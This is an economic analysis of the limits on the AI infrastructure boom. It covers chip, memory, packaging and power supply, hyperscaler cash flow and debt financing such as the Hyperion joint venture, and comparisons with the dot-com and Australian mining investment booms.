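Producing the chips for an AI server involves making processors, making memory, and joining the two in a single package. Shortages have moved among these three steps during the boom.

TSMC makes most of the world's advanced processors. Its total capacity has historically grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage a year, according to 박 (2026) in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"*, a report on the company's October earnings call. The supply of AI chips has grown much faster, partly because AI companies have taken over production lines that used to serve phone makers. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* reports that AI chips will take about 86% of TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity by 2027. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD all moved to this process in 2026.

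This source of growth will soon run out. Once AI has 86% of the capacity, taking the remaining 14% would raise AI output by only 16%. Further growth has to come from new factories, better yields, or chip designs that get more computing from each wafer, the silicon disc on which manufacturers make chips.

TSMC has nearly 25 building projects under way, including 13 plants for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan and five or six plants abroad (张, 2026, *台积电法说会*). The building for its second Arizona factory is finished, and production there should start in the third quarter of 2027. An extra 3-nanometre plant in Tainan, announced in October 2026, should start production in the first half of 2028. So a new plant takes TSMC a year and a half or more from decision to production, even at a site where it already operates. The company expects supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026.

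Packaging capacity has grown much faster. Epoch AI and TrendForce give the following figures for CoWoS, TSMC's method of mounting processors and memory side by side. The increases and growth rates are calculated from the midpoint of each range.

| Year | Capacity (wafers a month) | Yearly increase | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | | |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | +23,000 | 159% |
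| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | +32,500 | 87% |
| 2026 | 120,000–140,000 | +60,000 | 86% |
| 2027 (plan) | about 208,000 | +78,000 | 60% |

Epoch AI compiled the packaging capacity figures up to 2025, and TrendForce estimated the later ones. In 2026 capacity grew about as fast as hyperscaler spending in Vanguard's series. In 2027 TSMC plans to expand its packaging capacity by at least 60%, while analysts expect hyperscaler spending to rise by a little over 40%, so TrendForce expects the severe packaging shortage to start easing that year.

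Memory production is harder to expand. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers make by stacking memory chips so that data can move in and out faster. It uses about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary memory. If a manufacturer that makes 100 units of ordinary memory switches a tenth of its wafers to high-bandwidth memory, it will make 90 units of ordinary memory and about three of high-bandwidth memory. Its total output falls by nearly 7%, and phone and computer makers have to compete for 10% less ordinary memory.

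The market for high-bandwidth memory grew from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025, according to Micron estimates that Epoch AI uses.

Chips are probably the slowest input for now, judging by evidence from 2026. When TSMC plans its capacity, it checks how much electricity its customers can get, how far along their buildings are and whether they can pay. It has sent staff to the United States to check power supplies and construction. Even after these checks, it says demand exceeds what it can produce. TSMC benefits when customers believe chips are scarce, but it would also have to pay for any factories it didn't need.

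Electricity could become the slowest input to expand as chip supply grows. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts to run, including cooling and other equipment. Chip-packaging capacity has nearly doubled since then, while a gas turbine ordered from GE Vernova may not arrive until 2031.

### Why manufacturers hesitate

A manufacturer that builds for the peak of a boom may own empty factories afterwards. Suppose a chip plant costs $20 billion, takes two years to build and then runs for ten. After running costs, it earns $4 billion a year at full capacity and $1 billion at half capacity. If demand stays high for all ten years, the plant earns $40 billion. If demand halves after three years, it earns $19 billion, less than it cost to build.

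Construction time makes the investment riskier because the longer a plant takes to build, the further ahead its owner has to forecast demand. If this plant had opened immediately, it would have had five good years instead of three and earned $25 billion, enough to cover its cost. Suppliers of chip-making equipment have reason to be even more cautious, because the accelerator causes even larger swings in their orders.

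Manufacturers can also respond to demand by running existing plants harder, raising prices or asking customers to share the risk. Buyers of on-site power systems now commonly pay 10–15% in advance to hold a place in the queue, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. If a buyer cancels, the supplier keeps some cash and can offer the place to the next customer.

TSMC's caution about adding capacity may have contributed to the present chip shortage. SemiAnalysis believes that TSMC underestimated AI demand for years and can't build enough capacity for at least two more, according to The Decoder. In October, TSMC raised its forecast of 2026 sales growth to 44% but left its capital budget unchanged (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026). It may have kept the budget at $60–64 billion, already a record, because chip-making equipment is also in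 short supply, rather than out of caution. Analysts' forecasts for 2027 range from $75 billion to $90 billion, 21–45% above the midpoint of the 2026 budget.

Power companies face a similar choice, but their assets last much longer. *An Inflection Point for the U.S. Power Sector* (Taylor and Reolfi, 2026) lists uncertain demand from data centres and the shortage of turbines among the main obstacles to new gas plants. Yet developers cancelled only 1.5 of the 51.6 gigawatts of fossil-fuel plants they had planned at the start of 2025, so doubts about demand had not yet deterred many of them.

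### Higher prices or more computing

Spending can rise because companies buy more equipment or because the same equipment costs more. Only buying more equipment adds to computing capacity and real investment.

Suppose a $41 billion campus includes $8 billion of memory, and the price of memory doubles. The campus now costs $49 billion, so a company that builds one a year spends about 20% more for the same amount of computing.

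If the budget is fixed, higher memory prices also reduce construction. At $49 billion per gigawatt, $1.2 trillion buys 24 gigawatts instead of 29. Spending on buildings and power infrastructure falls from about $380 billion to $318 billion, because more of the budget goes to memory makers, most of which are in Asia. Companies could therefore report flat total spending while their spending on what American workers produce falls.

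Something like this could happen in 2027. According to 金融界, UBS expects AI investment to rise that year mainly because of rising memory costs. Its estimates don't show how much of the increase comes from price alone. Soto and colleagues suggest watching South Korean export prices for memory and comparing capital spending with construction. They say that if spending keeps rising while construction levels off, shortages may be the cause, though companies may also be shifting money to software and running costs.

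TSMC's sales also depend on both price and quantity. If its capacity grew by 8% in 2026, sales growth of 44% would mean that each unit of capacity brought in a third more revenue. Part of that increase would come from higher prices and factories running closer to capacity, and part from a shift to advanced chips that do more computing.

Gigawatts have the opposite problem because they don't capture improvements in chips. Replacing a server with one that does twice as much work on the same electricity adds computing but no gigawatts. When power is scarce, companies have a strong reason to make such replacements, even at a much higher price. BloombergNEF lists faster replacement of chips as one way the industry could use the 63 gigawatts' worth of chips that would otherwise lack power.

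A shortage of electricity limits new sites more than it limits spending. Suppose the United States had 100 gigawatts of AI data centres and couldn't add any more. Replacing the computing equipment every five years, at $28 billion per gigawatt, would still cost $560 billion a year. Most of that would go on imported servers, so US construction could fall sharply while hyperscalers still reported high capital spending.

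### A shorter boom or a longer one

AllianceBernstein expects physical limits to "slow and prolong the boom rather than stop it". Janus Henderson's *Data center power* argues that the main risk is building too little, because investors who fear a glut are counting projects on paper, many of which developers can't deliver. But if supply can't grow, spending can't either, and it stops adding to GDP growth sooner than it would have without the shortage.

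A simple example shows both effects. Companies want to open 120 gigawatts in the United States over six years, with openings peaking in year 3. Shortages limit them to 20 gigawatts in year 2 and 22 gigawatts in each later year, so they finish some projects later than planned. Each gigawatt costs $41 billion, American producers receive a quarter of the money, and GDP stays at $31 trillion.

| Year | Wanted (GW) | Built under limits (GW) | Contribution without limits (points) | Contribution with limits (points) |
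|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 15 | | |
| 2 | 25 | 20 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 35 | 22 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 20 | 22 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 5 | 15 | 22 | −0.17 | 0 |
| 6 | 10 | 19 | −0.17 | −0.10 |

When electricity, construction labour and chips are in short supply, AI spending adds much less to growth in years 2 and 3 and nothing in year 4. The sharp fall that would otherwise come in year 4 doesn't happen, because companies are still working through projects they couldn't finish earlier. Shortages therefore make spending level off sooner and fall less afterwards.

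The suppliers' caution has the same effect. If they had built enough factories to deliver 35 gigawatts in year 3, 43% of that capacity would have stood idle a year later.

The benefit in later years depends on whether customers still want the delayed projects. By the end of year 3, companies have built 18 gigawatts less than they wanted. Suppose they then cancel all the delayed projects and need only 10 new gigawatts a year, perhaps because better software has reduced the computing they need. Construction drops from 22 to 10 gigawatts, which takes 0.4 points off growth. This is still a smaller fall than there would have been without limits, when construction would have dropped from 35 to 10 gigawatts and taken 0.83 points off growth.

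Real backlogs may offer less protection than they seem to. Companies that expect long waits have a reason to order more than they need or reserve places with several suppliers. Once waiting times shorten, they can drop the extra orders, and a backlog of several years can shrink quickly. Advance payments of 10–15% discourage this, but forfeiting them is a small loss for a company that no longer needs the equipment.

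So far, these limits have also risen too fast to hold spending flat. Hyperscaler spending nearly doubled in 2026 despite shortages of chips, turbines and electricians, although some of the increase came from higher prices. Planned chip packaging capacity leaves room for further growth in 2027, but the supply of memory and advanced processors looks tighter. The number of gigawatts built could level off while rising prices continue to increase total spending.

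New supply may also arrive as demand weakens. TSMC's second Arizona factory should start production in late 2027, and its extra Tainan plant and Hitachi's transformer factory in 2028. Several forecasters expect AI's contribution to growth to peak or fade around the same time. If demand slows in 2028, the added supply could make chip prices drop sharply. Gas turbines would probably stay scarce for longer, since GE Vernova has customers waiting into the 2030s and data centre operators make up only about a fifth of its buyers.

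## Limits set by cash flow and borrowing

A company that can get chips, electricity and builders still has to pay for them. Operating cash flow is the cash a business earns before capital spending, and free cash flow is what remains afterwards. Capital spending can grow faster than operating cash flow for a few years if a company starts with cash to spare. Once capital spending uses up all the operating cash flow, the company needs outside money to keep increasing spending faster than that cash flow grows.

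*Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the five hyperscalers spent $556.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026, while their operating cash flow was $542.9 billion. Spending exceeded operating cash flow for the first time in data going back to 2011. Ehsan's figures imply that a year earlier the companies spent about 66% of their operating cash flow. Since then, spending had doubled and operating cash flow had grown 29%.

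### Why outside funding has to keep rising

Suppose capital spending and operating cash flow are both $800 billion, and cash flow grows 20% a year. To raise spending by 50% in a year, companies need another $400 billion. Growth in cash flow provides $160 billion, and lenders or shareholders have to provide the other $240 billion.

| Year | Operating cash flow ($bn) | Spending, growing 50% a year ($bn) | Outside money needed ($bn) | Spending with at most $240bn a year from outside ($bn) |
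|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 800 | 0 | 800 |
| 1 | 960 | 1,200 | 240 | 1,200 |
| 2 | 1,152 | 1,800 | 648 | 1,392 |
| 3 | 1,382 | 2,700 | 1,318 | 1,622 |

In the last column, companies raise $240 billion every year, but the increase in spending falls from $400 billion in year 1 to $192 billion in year 2, so spending's contribution to GDP growth roughly halves. As with the credit impulse, a steady flow of borrowing supports the level of spending but doesn't add to its growth.

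If investors provided nothing in year 2, spending would drop to $1,152 billion, 4% less than in year 1. If cash flow also grew only 10% that year, spending would drop 12%.

The gap in 2027 could be close to the one in this example. In May 2026 Goldman Sachs projected operating cash flow of $980 billion for the five companies in 2027, according to Miami Herald's *Goldman Sachs spots a troubling big tech trend* (2026). The bank's later forecast of $1.2 trillion of capital spending would exceed that cash flow by $220 billion, before any dividends. If spending grew as fast as in 2026, it would approach $1.4 trillion and the gap would be about $420 billion.

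### Cash flow by company

The table shows the third quarter of 2026. The figures for Alphabet and Microsoft come from Ehsan, and those for Amazon and Meta from 第一财经's *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (2026). Amazon's operating cash flow is the sum of its reported capital spending and free cash flow.

| Company | Operating cash flow ($bn) | Capital spending ($bn) | Free cash flow ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 42.4 | 75.9 | −33.5 |
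| Alphabet | 42.3 | 51.4 | −9.1 |
| Meta | 32.8 | 34.9 | −2.1 |
| Microsoft | 58.0 | 39.4 | +18.6 |
| Total | 175.5 | 201.6 | −26.1 |

Microsoft's figure excludes finance leases, and including them would raise its spending to $45.2 billion. Microsoft was the only one of the four that could still pay for its data centres with cash from its own business.

The four companies' cash spending rose 108% from a year earlier, while their operating cash flow rose only 10.4%, according to 中财网's *AI基建狂飙推高资本开支 自由现金流承压但收入增速亮眼* (2026). Part of the weakness in operating cash flow was temporary, because Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion European Union fine and built up stocks of the AI chips it sells to other companies. Over a full year, Amazon's operating cash flow grew 29%, to $168.3 billion, but its free cash flow fell from $14.8 billion to −$42.4 billion, according to Amazon (2026).

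Oracle has planned its spending around outside money. In February 2026 it announced a $50 billion financing programme to pay for construction in its fiscal year to May 2027. Wachter and Wachter estimate its capital spending in 2027 at $105 billion, more than the $90 billion of revenue Oracle forecast for that fiscal year.

The rating agency S&P expects free operating cash flow at the five hyperscalers and SpaceX to be negative in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only around 2029.

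### The cut in share buybacks

Companies found some of the money by buying back fewer shares. The five hyperscalers spent $13.6 billion on buybacks in the first nine months of 2026, down 83% from $81.8 billion a year earlier. Alphabet and Meta, which had bought back $66.5 billion between them, stopped, according to 金融界's *微软等五家科技巨头的AI支出激增挤压回购，2026年前九个月合计回购额同比削减83%* (2026). Amazon has bought none since 2022. Dividends rose slightly, to $37 billion.

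Capital spending increased by about $278 billion between the two periods. Higher operating cash flow covered $121 billion of that, and lower buybacks covered another $68 billion. After capital spending, dividends and buybacks, the companies went from a surplus of about $28 billion to a shortfall of $65 billion. They can't cut buybacks by that much again, because few remain and nearly all of those are Microsoft's.

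Fewer buybacks also slow the growth of earnings per share. Alphabet's buybacks cut its share count by 9.5% between the end of 2020 and 2025, which alone added about 2% a year to earnings per share. That boost has ended just as depreciation is rising.

Investors may tolerate prolonged negative free cash flow (FCF) if profits hold up. Mark Schilsky of JPMorgan says they care "so much more about EPS than FCF". Alphabet's shares nevertheless fell more than 12% the day after it reported third-quarter results. That is only weak evidence against his view, because earnings per share (EPS) and advertising revenue had also missed expectations.

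### Where the outside money comes from

Bonds are the simplest source. The company borrows in its own name and owes the money whether or not its data centres earn anything. The hyperscalers issued about $120 billion of bonds in 2025, up from an average of $28 billion a year from 2020 to 2024, and exceeded the 2025 total in the first half of 2026, according to Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?*. In October Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds, its first dollar bonds since 2017.

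When a hyperscaler leases a data centre, a developer borrows to build it and the hyperscaler pays rent. Lenders accept this because the hyperscaler has a strong credit rating. The hyperscaler reports less capital spending, but the construction still counts in GDP. Van Nieuwerburgh reports that the rating agency Moody's found about $970 billion of lease commitments at the hyperscalers, of which $660 billion was not on their balance sheets. Microsoft's commitments on leases that had not yet begun rose from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026.

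Private credit means loans from investment funds instead of banks or the public bond market. These funds lend to developers and to smaller companies that rent out computing power, some of which pledge their GPUs as collateral. If a borrower stops paying, the lender can sell the chips, but nobody knows what they will be worth in a few years.

In a securitisation, a separate company collects rent or loan payments and sells notes backed by them. It pays senior noteholders first and junior noteholders last. If it has sold $800 million of senior notes and $200 million of junior notes, a loss of $150 million falls entirely on the junior noteholders.

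Chicago Booth gives these estimates of outstanding AI infrastructure debt, which exclude leases that have not begun.

| Type of debt | Amount ($bn) |
|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' own bonds | 520 |
| Loans for particular projects and data centres | 250 |
| Private credit (rough estimate) | 200 |
| Infrastructure and asset-backed securities | 60 |
| Loans to computing firms secured on GPUs and other assets | 35 |

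Hyperscalers have relied on bonds much more than analysts expected. In 2025 Morgan Stanley projected that, over the four years to 2028, AI infrastructure would need about $800 billion of private credit and $200 billion of corporate debt. The hyperscalers issued more than $200 billion of bonds within 18 months.

Companies can also raise money they never have to repay by selling new shares. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes in the third quarter. The newsletter ARPU (2026), citing the data firm FactSet, puts the company's equity raise at $84 billion. At Alphabet's late-October market value, that would be about 2.4% of its shares, enough to undo a little more than a year of past buybacks. Meta is creating a new class of shares that it could sell without weakening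 Mark Zuckerberg's control (Phillips, 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*).

### Who owns and owes what at Hyperion

In a joint venture, a hyperscaler shares ownership of a data centre with outside investors. The best-known example is Hyperion, a campus in Louisiana that Meta will use. It will have about two gigawatts of capacity and cost around $30 billion. Meta owned all of it before selling 80% for about $2.5 billion to funds run by Blue Owl, a private credit firm. The joint venture, called Beignet, borrowed $27 billion in October 2025. BlackRock bought more than $3 billion of the bonds, according to Fortune (2025).

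Beignet, not Meta, owes the bondholders. Meta has agreed to rent the whole campus under five successive four-year leases, from June 2029 to 2049, but it can leave at the end of any of them. If it does, the part it gives up is put up for sale, and Meta pays the difference if the price is below a guaranteed minimum. For example, if the minimum were $20 billion and the campus sold for $12 billion, Meta would pay $8 billion. The guarantee covers the first 16 years of operation, according to MBI Deep Dives' *The coming debt deluge?*.

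Meta also carries much of the construction risk. The blogger findvalue23 explains in *Study* that Meta must pay full rent even if the campus is late, in return for credits that it recovers gradually. Meta also covers any cost above 105% of the budget.

These promises made the bonds nearly as safe as Meta's own. S&P rated them A+, one notch below Meta, and lenders competed hard for the deal because of the guarantee, according to Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025). Beignet still pays 6.58% interest, at least one percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates the extra cost at more than $5 billion over the life of the bonds, and Meta will pay it through higher rent.

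In return, Meta keeps the debt off its balance sheet. Under American accounting rules, the future rent and the guarantee don't appear there yet either, though Meta will have to honour one or the other. Van Nieuwerburgh argues that this protects Meta's share price, because investors value it as a software company and might pay less for its shares if it looked like an infrastructure builder.

Debt pays for 90% of the campus, so a 10% fall in its value would wipe out the owners' stake. Meta would be most likely to leave when it needed less computing. Other companies would probably need less then too, so the campus would sell for little just when the guarantee came due.

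Outside investors seem to be paying mainly for the longest-lasting parts of data centers. At Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, the buildings and power infrastructure for two gigawatts of capacity would cost $26 billion, close to the whole Hyperion budget. The computing equipment, which hyperscalers mostly buy with their own money, would cost another $56 billion.

### Borrowing in 2027

According to 央广网's *算力狂欢的“倒计时”，投行测算AI资本开支拐点渐近* (2026), JPMorgan expects AI companies to raise $450 billion in 2027 from investment-grade bonds, which rating agencies consider relatively safe. That is up from $368 billion in 2026. The bank expects riskier borrowers to raise another $65 billion, and $25–35 billion to come from securitisations. The total of $540–550 billion would help finance capital spending that the bank puts at $1.4 trillion.

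The $82 billion increase in investment-grade borrowing is much smaller than the total. Not all of it will add to spending in 2027, because companies will borrow much of the money early for projects in 2028. JPMorgan expects growth in quarterly capital spending to slow sharply, perhaps to zero, by early 2028.

The bank also thinks the bond market is near its limit. It expects new data centres to cost $7 trillion from 2027 to 2031, with $2.9 trillion coming from equity, mostly companies' own cash flow. If lenders supplied the rest, they would provide an average of $820 billion a year, about 50% more than JPMorgan's total for 2027.

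### AI labs as customers

Much of the money to repay this debt has to come from a few AI labs. In a securities filing of 2 November 2026, Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and an operating loss of $567 million. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, mostly because of an accounting charge. It also disclosed about $895 billion in spending commitments, mainly for computing and infrastructure, as Fortune reported.

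Anthropic's commitments equal 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter pace of $68 billion a year. If they fell due evenly over seven years, it would owe $128 billion a year, nearly twice its current revenue, before paying its staff. Revenue grew 47% in the quarter, and two more quarters of such growth would raise it above $128 billion a year. If revenue grew 10% a quarter, that would take seven quarters.

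For cloud companies, such commitments are orders. Amazon's cloud business has a backlog of $578 billion, and Microsoft has $677 billion of contracted revenue still to come, though AI labs account for only part of these totals. The orders support borrowing only if customers can pay and can't easily cancel. Chicago Booth warns that a ten-year contract offers little protection if the customer can leave after 90 days.

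### Suppliers that fund their buyers

Some suppliers also help fund their customers' purchases. Google has agreed to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic and Amazon up to $25 billion, according to the blog IP Carrier (2026). Both companies rent computing capacity to Anthropic.

Such deals can make a supplier's finances look stronger. Suppose a cloud company buys $10 billion of shares in an AI lab, and the lab spends the $10 billion renting the company's computers. The cloud company has no more cash than before. But the rent adds $10 billion to its operating cash flow, while the share purchase counts as a financial investment, which free cash flow excludes. Its free cash flow is therefore $10 billion higher than without the deal, before subtracting the cost of running the computers.

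Stakes in AI labs also produce paper profits. Amazon (2026) reported net income of $62.6 billion for the second quarter, including $53.4 billion of pre-tax gains that came mainly from its investments in Anthropic. Amazon can't spend those gains on data centres unless it sells the shares or borrows against them.

Other suppliers guarantee debt. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a deal in which investors committed $34.5 billion to a new company that buys Google-designed AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the investors. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, guarantees $30 billion of the debt, and most of the guaranteed notes pay 5.75% interest. The $4.5 billion outside the guarantee pays 8.5% because it is not guaranteed and is repaid last.

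If Anthropic stopped paying while all the debt was outstanding, and the chips sold for $15 billion, Broadcom would owe the senior investors the other $15 billion. The junior investors would lose their $4.5 billion.

Google gives similar support to five data centre projects for Anthropic, which carry $15.2 billion of debt. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on AI computing, since investors arranged much of this lending before Anthropic's revenue surged. But the deals are better evidence of confidence in Broadcom and Google, because investors lent only 13% of the money for chips without a guarantee.

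Chicago Booth compares Broadcom's promise to the bond insurance sold before the 2008 financial crisis. Broadcom earns much of its money from AI chips, so it would be weakest in the same downturn that made its customers default.

### The profits needed to justify the spending

In January, Goldman Sachs estimated that these companies need over $1 trillion of annual profit to match their past returns, compared with an expected $450 billion in 2026. Edwards reported that Goldman assumed capital spending would average $500 billion a year from 2025 to 2027. Vanguard's later figures average about $760 billion a year over the same period. If the required profit rises in proportion, it is now above $1.5 trillion.

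That is a demanding standard, because these companies' past returns were unusually high. Wachter and Wachter assume a return of 15%. They expect the companies to spend $2,452 billion from 2024 to 2027, of which about $620 billion would replace old assets at the pre-boom pace. A 15% return on the rest is roughly $275 billion a year after depreciation, so profits would have to rise by about 60% from $450 billion, instead of more than tripling.

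Wachter and Wachter write that the companies risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow in line with their spending. That seems too strong for Microsoft, which still has free cash flow, but more plausible for Oracle or smaller firms that have borrowed against their chips.

### Room to borrow or hidden leverage

The largest companies could borrow much more. In May Goldman Sachs put the hyperscalers' net debt at $206 billion, up from $69 billion at the start of 2025. That was 0.3 times their yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation, which implies earnings of about $690 billion. Raising net debt to one year's earnings would provide another $480 billion. That would cover a $240 billion gap for two years, but not two years of 50% growth in spending, which would require $888 billion in the worked example.

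A plateau would also improve these companies' finances. If spending in the example stayed at $1,200 billion after year 1, the gap would shrink to $48 billion in year 2, and cash flow would exceed spending by $182 billion in year 3. Strong companies therefore have no financial need to cut spending after a plateau, as long as their cash flow keeps growing.

The argument for worrying is that companies have debts that ordinary measures miss. Moody's found $660 billion of lease commitments, and adding them would raise the ratio from 0.3 to about 1.3. The higher ratio overstates the immediate burden because rent is due over many years, but companies can't stop paying it when business weakens. A company that earns $100 billion before rent, pays $10 billion in rent and spends the rest on new equipment would have to cut equipment spending by 11% if those earnings fell by 10%. If its rent were $40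 billion, it would have to cut equipment spending by 17%.

Weaker borrowers could turn a plateau in spending into a fall. If spending levelled off and AI shares dropped, as they did in late 2026, investors might give the labs less money. If labs couldn't pay their rent, developers would be unable to repay loans, and suppliers would have to honour their guarantees. Lenders might then sell many used chips at once, which would lower the value of the chips securing other loans. Van Nieuwerburgh adds that hyperscalers with spare capacity may give up rented buildings before the ones they own, so landlords would suffer early.

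Refinancing has become less of a concern since Hyperion-style bonds gave borrowers more time to repay, according to PREA Quarterly (2026), a real estate investors' journal. But projects still depend on a few tenants, and GPUs can lose their value before their leases end.

Chicago Booth's stress test suggests the damage to lenders would be manageable. In a severe downturn, AI-linked shares lose $10–14 trillion and lenders lose $60–140 billion, or 6–13% of the debt in the table above. Most of the permanent losses fall not on banks but on private credit funds and the pension plans, endowments and insurers that invest in them. Because private loans rarely trade, these losses might emerge over several quarters, through failed refinancings and delayed projects. New lending could shrink during that time, and companies that had relied on it would have to cut spending even if banks were sound.

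## Earlier investment booms that stopped growing

American companies cut their spending on computers and telecom networks in 2001, and the economy went into recession. Australian mining companies made a much larger cut relative to the size of the economy after 2012, but GDP kept growing. American oil companies cut investment by about two thirds after 2014, and there was no recession then either. The contribution formula applies to all three booms, so the different outcomes must depend on what else was happening at the time.

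### How large the booms were

*Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), compares AI with earlier investment booms. In mid-2025, US spending on data centres and chip factories was about 1% of GDP. The shale oil boom was about the same size, and the rise in information technology (IT) investment during the dot-com boom was twice as large. Australia's mining boom was more than five times as large relative to the country's GDP.

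AI has moved up this ranking since then. Goldman Sachs puts US AI investment at 1.8% of GDP in 2026, close to the dot-com rise, and forecasts 2.5% for 2027, which would exceed it. The bank considers this normal, because spending on earlier technologies of similar importance peaked at 2–5% of GDP. Van Nieuwerburgh, however, projects a buildout averaging 3.6% of GDP a year, which would be larger than the American booms in canals, railways, electrification, highways and telecommunications.

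The size of an investment boom poorly predicts how much GDP growth slows afterward. In the cases that Aldasoro and colleagues studied, GDP growth was on average more than one percentage point lower after the boom than during it. The largest drop followed the dot-com boom, which was small relative to GDP.

### US telecom and computing, 1996 to 2002

Business spending on computers, software and communications equipment rose from $132 billion in 1990 to $402 billion, or about 4% of GDP, in 2000 (Doms 2004, *The Boom and Bust in Information Technology Investment*). The next table covers all types of equipment, including trucks and factory machines. Its figures come from *What Investment Patterns across Equipment and Industries Tell Us* (McCarthy 2004), except for the fifth column, which subtracts equipment's contribution from GDP growth. Growth rates run from the fourth quarter of one year to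 the fourth quarter of the next.

| Year | Growth in equipment and software | Contribution (points) | GDP growth | GDP growth from everything else (points) | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 14.9% | 1.3 | 4.8% | 3.5 | 9.3% |
| 1999 | 9.7% | 0.9 | 4.3% | 3.4 | 9.6% |
| 2000 | 5.2% | 0.5 | 2.3% | 1.8 | 9.7% |
| 2001 | −8.8% | −0.8 | 0.1% | 0.9 | 8.7% |
| 2002 | 3.3% | 0.3 | 2.9% | 2.6 | 8.1% |

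GDP growth fell by half, or 2.5 percentage points, between 1998 and 2000, while equipment spending was still rising and its share of GDP reached a peak. This fits the argument about AI, but slower growth in equipment spending accounts for only 0.8 points of the fall. The other 1.7 points came from the rest of the economy, which slowed partly because the Federal Reserve had raised interest rates to 6.5%.

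The larger loss came in 2001, when spending on equipment fell and its contribution to GDP growth dropped by 1.3 percentage points, more than half of that year's slowdown. In 2002 companies were still buying about 6% less equipment than in 2000, but they had stopped cutting, and the contribution turned positive.

There is even less sign that IT investment alone hurt GDP growth before IT spending fell. Doms estimates that IT investment added about 0.75 percentage points to GDP growth in each year from 1998 to 2000, then subtracted 0.4 in 2001. Much of the weakness in equipment spending in 2000 came from trucks, aircraft and other transport equipment. Companies also slowed their purchases of computers and software that year, but telephone companies bought much more communications equipment.

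IT spending never levelled off. In current dollars, it grew 16% in 2000 and fell nearly 17% in 2001, so the episode provides little evidence about a plateau, except that one may be too short to show up in annual figures.

Economy-wide profits in the national accounts peaked in 1997, three years before the investment boom ended. In the Kalecki-Levy equation, the federal budget's move into surplus and a wider trade deficit offset part of the boost to profits from investment. The operating earnings of S&P 500 companies held up longer, rising to about $56 a share in 2000, so shareholders in the largest companies had little warning from reported earnings before they fell to about $39 in 2001.

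### What debt and unused fibre added

Doms estimates that telecom companies accounted for more than two thirds of the drop in IT spending in 2001. Capital spending by listed telecom companies rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, then fell to $49 billion in 2002.

According to *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003), deregulation in 1996 and the spread of the internet made demand for telecommunications hard to forecast, and the forecasts were badly wrong. Rival companies also built the same networks side by side. A consultant told Gerena, writing for the Richmond Fed, that companies in Washington were laying fibre next to cables others had installed a month before. The mayor temporarily banned new trenches.

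McCarthy calculated how much profit growth the telephone industry needed to justify its purchases. The industry normally invested about 18% of the value of its equipment each year, but invested 33% at the peak. With standard assumptions about wear and prices, the peak rate made sense only if companies expected real profits to grow 9–10% a year, compared with 3.5% before the boom.

When those profits didn't arrive, companies had debts to repay and more cable than they could use. WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt. A company with spare fibre has no reason to lay more, and one with too much debt can't afford to. The two problems reinforced each other, and their combined effect may have been large. The Federal Reserve's FRB/US model, which takes account of falling computer prices, predicted that real IT investment would rise 7.9% in 2001. It fell 7.8%, according to the data available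 when Doms wrote.

Companies may also have bought some computers early to avoid the year 2000 bug, which would have left them with less to buy afterwards. McCarthy considers this important, but Doms finds that it accounted for only about $8 billion of the roughly $305 billion spent on software and hardware in 1998.

The Federal Reserve cut its interest rate from 6.5% to 1.75% during 2001, and the recession lasted eight months. By the end of 2003, IT spending was within 4% of its level three years earlier. In 2004 that spending added half a percentage point to GDP growth, down from more than 0.8 points a year in the late 1990s, according to the San Francisco Fed (2005). Much of the equipment was useful. Productivity grew by more than 4% a year in the three years after 2000, which suggests that overinvestment was concentrated in telecom and internet companies.

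### Australian mining after 2012

Chinese demand for iron ore, coal and gas set off Australia's boom. In 2013 investment in mines and gas projects was expected to reach 8% of GDP, according to Engineering News' *Investment in Aus resources sector to rise to 8% of GDP*. A Reserve Bank of Australia study, *The Effect of the Mining Boom on the Australian Economy* (2014), estimates that the boom raised real GDP by 6%, including the effect of higher export prices.

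Forecasters then expected mining investment to fall by almost four percentage points of GDP within a few years, the investment site InvestSMART reported. In November 2014 the Reserve Bank of Australia's *The Domestic Outlook and the Role of Mining* warned of a significant drag on growth. Mining investment fell by more than half and didn't reach its low until around 2019. But GDP kept growing by about 2.5% a year, while unemployment rose from about 5% to a little over 6%.

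Part of the fall in investment was a fall in imports. If, for illustration, half the money had gone on foreign equipment and services, a drop in investment of four points of GDP would take two points off Australian production, or half a point a year over four years.

Meanwhile, the new mines opened. The boom had more than doubled the resource industry's capital stock, and iron ore shipments were growing by about 15% a year, according to InvestSMART. If those exports were worth 4% of GDP, their growth alone added 0.6 points to annual GDP growth, enough to offset the half-point loss. Exports of liquefied natural gas followed later in the decade. By 2017 companies had completed nearly all the projects they had committed to during the boom, according to *The Resources Economy and the Terms of Trade Boom* (2017).

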